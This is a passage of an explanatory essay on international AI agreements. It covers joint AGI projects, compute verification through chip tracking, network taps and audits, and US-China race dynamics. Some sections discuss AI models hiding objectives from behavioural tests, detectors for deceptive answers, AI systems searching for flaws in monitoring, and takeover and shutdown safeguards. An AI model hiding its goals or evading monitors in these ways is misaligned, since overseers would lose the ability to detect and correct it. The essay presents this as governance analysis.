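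The list of major decisions also leaves out whether to pause training. Members would agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could cover pauses. If it did not, the United States alone could decide whether to pause, which is the choice that matters most for existential risk.

Intelsat is good evidence that allies can quickly build an important technology together. It is much weaker evidence that a joint project can end a race, because the United States founded it partly to win one. The Soviet Union never joined and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small and harmless, but a small rival AI project could still be dangerous.

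### Macron's coalition

In the best-known recent call for a joint project, French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that countries unwilling to become "vassals" of Washington or Beijing should pool their computing power and investment. According to Technomedia's *Intelligence artificielle : ce qu'Emmanuel Macron a dit à la tribune de l'ONU* (2026), he invited Europeans, Canada, Brazil, India, Indonesia, African countries, the Gulf states and Singapore to build a shared open-source frontier model. The proposal has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

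Macron wants these countries to compete, and in the same speech he promised continued support for the French developer Mistral AI. In June, at the end of a week in which Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, he had called for alternatives to the United States and China (Lellouche's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (2026)). By December he was urging Europe to speed up its AI investment to keep pace with both countries (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)). He has also called for an "international organisation" for AI in a statement alongside Pope Leo XIV (Noovo Info's *IA* (2026)), but that is separate from the shared model.

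An open model would suit Macron's aim, since no foreign government or company could cut off a country that had its own copy. This approach would be nearly the opposite of MAGIC's, under which staff could go to prison for releasing a model. The coalition's members could not recall an open model if it turned out to be dangerous.

The coalition could still lead to a more cautious project by giving its members bargaining power. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft manufacturer, unless the United States agreed to share control of its own project. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but their technology was too far behind, so they negotiated the best terms they could get. Macron's coalition would likewise need to come close to the frontier before the United States took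 its threat seriously, and by then it would have intensified the race.

### When one more project makes things worse

A joint project lowers existential risk only if rivals stop, the project is more careful than they were, and its owners do not misuse it. An example with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose four companies are racing, each with a 4 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A joint project would take more care, so its chance is 2 per cent. All these chances are independent.

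| Who is building advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four companies | 15% |
| The joint project alone | 2% |
| The joint project and one company that refuses to stop | 6% |
| The joint project and all four companies | 17% |
| The same five, with each company's risk rising to 5% as it hurries to keep up | 20% |

The joint project carries half the risk of any one company, but it increases the total risk unless at least one company stops. Macron's proposal does not call for any company to stop, so on these figures it belongs in the last two rows. A shared safety laboratory that built no frontier models would not add to the total risk in this way. If its methods cut each company's risk from 4 per cent to 3, the total would fall from 15 per cent to 11 without a ban.

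The Forethought plan falls somewhere in between. Members would stop competing with the project, and countries that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, but not as a founder, since Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. To gain a big lead over any remaining rivals, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That lead would allow it to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner and considers the tradeoff worthwhile, but it is worthwhile only if the project does slow down when it should.

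A monopoly can wait without losing to a competitor, but its owners can still be impatient. Members of Forethought's proposed organisation would receive a share of the profits, and MAGIC would attract countries partly by promising them economic gains, so a long pause would cost the owners money in both cases. Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, which could lead to an AI takeover. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. MAGIC's secrecy would also make mistakes harder to catch, because only cleared staff would see new methods, whereas rival companies and independent scientists could examine them under Plan A.

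### Who would control the project

The third condition, that the owners do not misuse the project, becomes harder to meet as the first two are met. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions an AGI follows. If the AGI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other country, which would make the project a world government that nobody had voted for.

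A company's own government can restrain it, because the government has police and soldiers and can take the company over. Other countries can restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding the machines that make chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it would have more military power and could contain the whole chip supply chain. In the example above, the exclusive project would lose its advantage over the four companies if the chance of its owners using it to establish a permanent tyranny were more than about 13 per cent.

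Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because a coalition's members can restrain each other. It proposes that the members be democracies, whose leaders seldom want to become dictators. It also proposes fixed voting shares, because if votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

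The plan for an Intelsat-style project adds physical safeguards against the United States, which would host half the data centres. The leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut the data centres down. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founding countries agreed. The AI's own instructions would forbid loyalty to any one country or person.

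These safeguards are better than relying on votes, but Forethought is unsure whether splitting the model is technically feasible. An American president determined to take over would also control the territory where half the shut-off switches were located. Whether the remaining danger is acceptable depends on the alternative. A coalition spreads power more widely than an American government project would, but concentrates it more than several well-regulated companies would, and Forethought counts this concentration among its main hesitations.

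Forethought would also make the first rules temporary, as Intelsat's were, so that people could design permanent ones with help from advanced AI. Intelsat's members did renegotiate theirs, and from 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes. But the United States had agreed to renegotiate because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, whereas AGI might widen that lead. Under the draft treaty, members would have until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first, to agree on permanent rules. By then the leading member might no longer need anyone's agreement.

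## Can compliance be checked?

Most plans to limit AI would have inspectors count chips, which are easier to track than algorithms that an engineer can memorise and take elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs need large facilities and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and computing power can be measured, so a treaty can cap it. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so there are few factories to watch.

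Chips are easy to detect only in large numbers, though. At 700 watts each, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, draw about as much as four electric kettles.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things governments might want to confirm, such as how a company trained a model, which safety tests it ran and what people use the model for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces the task to checking four claims.

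| What the verifier has to confirm | What a violation might look like |
|---|---|
| Operators describe their work accurately | A company reports that it is running a chatbot while it trains a new model |
| The work they describe follows the rules | A company openly runs a model that lacks a required approval |
| Declared data centres do nothing else | Part of a site works on a project that nobody reported |
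| No large data centres are missing from the register | A warehouse holds 20,000 undeclared chips |

A government that wants to cheat will choose the least guarded route, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it on that route, however good the checks on the other three are. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, because checking anything smaller could mean intruding on small companies and even home computers.

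### Records, satellites and electricity meters

Inspectors can look for hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory. Sales records show how many chips a manufacturer shipped and to whom, and inspectors can compare the total with the number governments have declared.

American export controls show how much such records can miss. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers probably took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's computing power. Customs data can reveal smuggling without showing where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk's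 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total that is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of a million chips could mean anything from 100,000 to 10 million.

An agreement would help because China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones, and others would question a total well below outside estimates. But if China left out a modest number, nobody could prove it from sales records alone.

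Satellites and electricity data provide a second check. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from a large data centre, and investigators can roughly estimate its computing from its power consumption. Investigators cannot easily tell what the machines are for, since climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often investigators using power data would mistake other work for AI training. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

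Cloud companies' records reveal more because, for billing and other commercial purposes, they already log which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. Software that analyses such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, nobody was trying to fool it, and researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records also don't cover companies that use their own chips.

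### Inside the data centre

Inspectors can check some things on site by counting the racks, comparing serial numbers with the register and looking for signs of tampering. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, finds precedents for intrusive visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and that state has no right to refuse, although no country has yet used this power.

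A visitor looking at a rack of chips cannot tell whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Inspectors need instruments to tell the difference, and some could be built into the chips. Secure boot stops a chip from running unapproved system software, and the approved software could keep a log for inspectors. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. An inspector could use it to test a company's model and learn only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has used a version of it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

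These features require trust in whoever made the chip. China would hesitate to let American chips report on its data centres, and the United States would hesitate to believe reports from Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions.

Instruments outside the chips avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them, and engineers could fit some of them to existing data centres. Network taps would record the data passing between chips. Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use, so inspectors could check whether the declared work fully accounts for the readings.

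Taps could expose trade secrets, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this. A tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the data passing through. The company would keep the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without revealing it. If the company had altered anything, the fingerprint would no longer match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system in which auditors choose records at random and machines with no outside connection repeat the computations.

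Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking them all. Suppose a company has falsified 300 records and auditors recheck a random 1 per cent of all its records (both figures are illustrative). The auditors would miss every false record with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the company had falsified only ten, it would escape about nine times out of ten. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a long prohibited training run, which would take many false records to hide, than a brief violation.

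### Insiders and spies

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each person on the project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year (an illustrative figure), and they decide independently, the chance of exposure that year is 63 per cent with 100 staff and 10 per cent with ten.

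Perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills that matter to frontier AI development, so inspectors could interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but researchers would be less willing to accuse their government of cheating in front of its officials. Better lie detectors would help. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

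AI companies are trying to automate research, and a project that relied mostly on AI systems would have few people who could inform on it. The methods governments could adopt most quickly might therefore be much weaker by the time they signed an agreement.

Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission by intercepting communications, recruiting agents and tracing payments for chips and staff. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that leaves a physical trace. Agencies may also be unable to share their evidence without exposing its source. A government could therefore be certain of a violation and still fail to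 convince its partners, who will remember the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### How much several methods detect together

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer would check all four claims in the table by itself, so each could catch what the others missed.

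Suppose three independent layers have a 50, 40 and 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The violation goes undetected only if all three miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of the time. Together, the layers detect it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the best layer alone.

In practice, the layers share weaknesses. Network taps and sensors both fail if nobody knows that the data centre exists, and a security service that frightens staff would silence both whistleblowers and interviewees. Suppose one violation in four escapes all three layers for a shared reason. For each layer's overall success rate to stay the same, the layers must catch 67, 53 and 40 per cent of the remaining violations. Together they catch 91 per cent of the remaining violations, which is 68 per cent of the total.

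| How the three layers relate | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 79% |
| One violation in four escapes all of them for the same reason | 68% |
| The two weaker layers catch only what the strongest also catches | 50% |
| The violator finds a route that only the weakest layer covers | 30% |

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three layers had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a compliant country, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary pause at the data centre.

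A correct alarm can also come too late. In the Forethought essay on Plan A, Davidson warns that a delay of several days might be enough for a country to complete a burst of rapid AI self-improvement. The country might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring. Davidson proposes safeguards that would stop AI systems everywhere from doing such work.

### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

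Plan A sets an unusually precise target of tracking 98.5 per cent of chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would reach it by keeping chips at audited "whitesites" and giving each other enough information to check the count. No two countries have tried these arrangements, so the figure is a forecast of how well they would work. The plan also assumes that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that it would take about ten years to build up useful amounts of computing power that nobody could track.

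The smuggling estimates show how hard the 98.5 per cent target would be to meet. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and only about 30,000 could have gone missing under the target. Even with perfect records of the legal chips, inspectors would have had to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones.

How much harm the missing chips could do depends on the agreement. Running at full speed, 30,000 H100s could reach the MIRI agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. Under Plan A the same chips would be less of a threat, because the monitored projects would have about 65 times as many and would still be advancing. An agreement that freezes progress therefore needs a more complete count of chips than one that slows it.

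### What could be ready, and when

The most hopeful detailed assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They chose to assume difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training across many small sites, algorithms would improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI.

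They concluded that governments could check many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although checking some would require major investment in equipment. They expected some activities, particularly the use of AI in weapons and other mobile devices, to remain very hard to check for technical and political reasons. They also concluded that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security risks of checking later agreements.

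| Agreement | Could governments check it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies in computer systems and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

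So a joint research project is much easier to check than a limit on training, which depends on regulating what data centres compute. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues consider workable, governments would need to develop special monitoring devices and install them in data centres. They would also need to build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, where they could run tests without seeing each other's secrets. The report estimates that this could take a few years if governments made a serious effort.

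Ansari is less optimistic about changing the chips themselves. The paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. These include meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits automatically. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they would be weak against a determined cheat. One proposal for secure circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle, but nobody has built a working prototype.

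Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in earnest at the start of 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is too late for Plan A's deal in 2029, which is why equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres matters so much. Delay could also make it harder to get any new feature into most chips, because chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries.

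Some of the add-on equipment has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system Amodo is building to recheck the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. These projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre. The think tank IFP has urged the US government to fund more research, build a fully verifiable data centre and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without their cooperation.

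### Research on a handful of chips

The MIRI agreement also restricts research, which is harder to check than training. Barnett (2025), cited by Scher, found that around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 required less than eight H100s' worth of computing. That is below the 16-chip level at which the agreement's monitoring begins, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

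Researchers can't do everything at a small scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs. A secret team that wanted to be sure of its results would need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions or make violations less likely, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. AI could read all of a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tampered with the reviewing system. Companies could also register research plans in advance, and chip factories could check that new designs did not come from banned research.

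Criminal penalties might do more than any of these methods. Scher estimates that they would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though the paper calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement in algorithms that now takes a year would take at least ten years. However, if AI systems could do the research, a few lawbreakers might achieve far more than they could by themselves.

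The AI Futures Project's Plan A would avoid much of this difficulty by making research public. Inspectors would still have to look for secret work, but most researchers would have no reason to hide what they were doing.

### What testing a model cannot establish

A company can obey every rule and still build a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a model scored below some level on a test, would not show that the limit or the test was the right one.

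Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, identify a deeper problem with testing. New AI laws and standards increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. But testers mostly examine a model's behaviour, and a model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model without one. Asking more questions or using more skilled testers makes concealment harder but cannot rule it out.

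Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model shows a particular bias or can do a particular task. But the conditional treaty would also rely on institutes to judge the risk of loss of control, where the absence of bad behaviour during testing is much weaker evidence.

Testers could learn more by examining the computations inside a model. In one experiment that the paper describes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that error rate, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false if a model deceived its users only once in every 10,000 answers (an illustrative figure). Outside testers also seldom get the access needed to use such detectors, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think that methods for interpreting models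 are mature enough to rely on alone.

### Why fixed limits wear out

A fixed limit on training becomes outdated and can end up either too low or too high. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so many more models will cross that line, including some that are no longer remarkable. That is a reason to raise the limit, and one group of researchers has proposed 10²⁶. But Finke observes that better data and algorithms allow progress to continue under any cap on computing, which is a reason to lower the limit.

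Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. It can fall because chips become cheaper or companies serve their customers more efficiently, even if training takes as much computing as before. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a training limit weakens 13-fold each year. The MIRI agreement's designers use an estimate of three-fold. Over five years, a three-fold annual improvement compounds to a factor of 243, and a 13-fold one to about 370,000.

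Cheaper use of AI is a separate problem, because an agreement that restricts only training would not cover use. If the trend applied to AI researchers, a secret project that could afford to run 1,000 of them this year could run 13,000 next year for the same money.

Growth in computing power also gives governments less time to react. During a pause, the most advanced permitted models stay the same while chips become better and more numerous, so a secret project could catch up with them faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement that two rivals can sustain as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In one example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If both rivals also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, it can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The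 numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but a halt lasting decades would probably also need limits on the growth of computing power.

### Models that anyone can download

Monitoring is least useful once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model. People can copy the weights without leaving a record. Even if inspectors confirmed that every large data centre was following the rules, thousands of people could be running the model on their own machines.

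Baker and colleagues leave most small-scale use outside their scheme, although they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few people use it. Chip features and network taps might one day show that a closely guarded model had stayed on approved machines, but they could not do so for a model that was already public.

Public models could also make secret research harder to find. AI systems are easy to copy, and Scher considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. If a public model became good at AI research, a secret project could use it without hiring anyone who might report the work. Scher therefore includes stopping the spread of such models among the 28 options, while acknowledging that this is a form of prevention rather than verification.

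Baker and colleagues think that no agreement is likely to keep a particular level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This could work well against cyberattacks, because companies can fix software flaws before most attackers have the tools to exploit them. It would be much less useful against an uncontrollable superintelligence, because there might be no defence to prepare.

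## Would the leading AI states join and stay?

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in. The United States and China could each refuse to join an agreement, or join and leave a few years later. Each country's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks the AI race is and what it expects the other to do.

### How fear changes the game

In the earlier example, two countries would each gain 10 by racing to build advanced AI, lose 5 by holding back while the other raced, and lose 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose each racer adds an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

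| Risk of 8% per racer | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −13, +2 |
| **US races** | +2, −13 | −6, −6 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (2 rather than 0) or races (−6 rather than −13). China is in the same position, so both race and end up with −6, although both would prefer the 0 they could get by holding back. Promises cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. An agreement would need to penalise a lone violator by more than 2, or by more than 4 if inspectors caught only half of all violations.

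Now suppose both governments come to think that people are more likely to lose control of AI, and that each racer adds a 12 per cent risk.

| Risk of 12% per racer | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −17, −2 |
| **US races** | −2, −17 | −14, −14 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now brings a loss, so each country would rather hold back if its rival does. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets −17, compared with −14 if it races too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. Each country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that its rival will.

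The tables differ only in the perceived risk. The higher it is, the less trust the countries need. When the perceived risk is 11 per cent, each country must be 80 per cent confident in its rival, but at 14 per cent it needs to be only 20 per cent confident.

Frightening only one government would not prevent a race. If China put the risk at 12 per cent and the United States put it at 8, the United States would race regardless, and China would race because it expected the United States to.

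### Why close races are dangerous

Countries that do race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk), and the team with the highest score (skill minus safety) builds the AI. Enmity between teams also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

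When every team knows how skilled the others are, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more careful, the team behind would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 20 per cent, and halving the lead instead would raise it to 80 per cent.

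Disaster also becomes more likely with more teams and, surprisingly, with more information. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, face a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If they know everyone's skill, the average risk is 67 per cent, because they often discover that they are nearly equal in skill. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent without this information and 83 per cent with it.

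The model's teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas inspections would show whether rivals are keeping to a limit, so this result is not an argument against inspections. In a stag hunt, evidence that a rival is holding back makes restraint easier. But an organisation that published each country's progress and left all of them free to race could do harm, particularly if the race were close.

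The model also assumes that every team must race. A government can choose not to, so the next question is whether it should want to win.

### A race that defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival. They conclude that anyone who believes these things should want to avoid a race.

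The first danger they identify is war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Secrecy would not solve the problem for the United States, because China has more reason to attack if its spies can't get into the project. If they can get in, China can keep up by stealing the results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

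The assumptions that motivate racing also make loss of control more likely. An AI system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so quickly that nobody could catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if people did control it, the few who gave it orders could dominate their own country as well as others. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which racing was supposed to protect.

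Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is much lower than the 60 per cent in the earlier example because they assume that racing is far worse than restraint even for the winner. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

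Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why the danger alone might not stop a government from building superintelligence. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the US government put its own country's interests ahead of humanity's.

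The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but many politicians don't. A president who expects AI to bring a large economic advantage but no sudden military one has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and may still want to be first. Leaders may also see the third danger differently from their citizens, since a leader who expects to control the superintelligence might not mind that it concentrates power.

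### Inspections that reveal too much

Even governments that want mutual restraint have to let others confirm it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this requirement often prevents agreements that would spare rivals the cost of an arms race. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it makes the country less secure, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. They find evidence of this in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

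Data centres have the same problem. An inspector who knows the location of every large site also knows where to aim missiles or send saboteurs. A count of the chips shows how much computing a country could use in a war. Records of what the chips are doing are the best evidence of compliance, but they might expose codebreaking, weapons design or the algorithms that keep a company ahead.

The two countries also have different things to hide. American companies have more to lose if their methods leak, while China might be more worried about revealing how far behind it is or which of its chips were smuggled.

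The second payoff table can show how much exposure a country should tolerate. Suppose counting chips would make each government 50 per cent confident that the other was holding back, and reading the records would make it 80 per cent confident (illustrative figures again). Each government needs 60 per cent confidence to hold back itself, so counting chips is not enough. With the records, holding back has an average payoff of −3.4, compared with −14 for an open race. A country should therefore let inspectors read its records only if it expects the exposure to lower its payoff by less than the difference, 10.6.

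Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that agreements on technologies with civilian and military uses depend on how easily inspectors can tell those uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is deeply built into the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes a great deal about both. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic on both points because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a secret, isolated government project, but it is much less true of companies that use the same data centres to train new models and answer customers' questions.

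Instruments that reveal little beyond whether a state is complying would reduce the problem. Vaynman's later book finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control between enemies possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, though not about inspections. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). AI safety was therefore on the same agenda as tariffs, which lets each side exchange concessions on one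 for concessions on the other, but also means a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

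The White House and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) give closely matching accounts of September's agreement, describing the same dialogue and the same channel. But Xinhua calls the subject artificial intelligence, while the White House says both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence".

The accounts of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November have much less in common. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It reports Xi's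 call for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but no remarks about AI from Trump.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November | On the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
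| Safety (November) | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Xi called for coordination and human control |
| Military AI (November) | Humans must always be involved in decisions | Not mentioned |

None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel might stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither could use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a more powerful model.

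On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Kratsios, his science adviser, had already rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". This hostility is a serious obstacle to a new UN agency and a smaller one to the MIRI agreement, whose council would begin with only the United States and China. But a government that dislikes foreign control would probably also object to Chinese inspectors approving American training runs.

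### China's two aims

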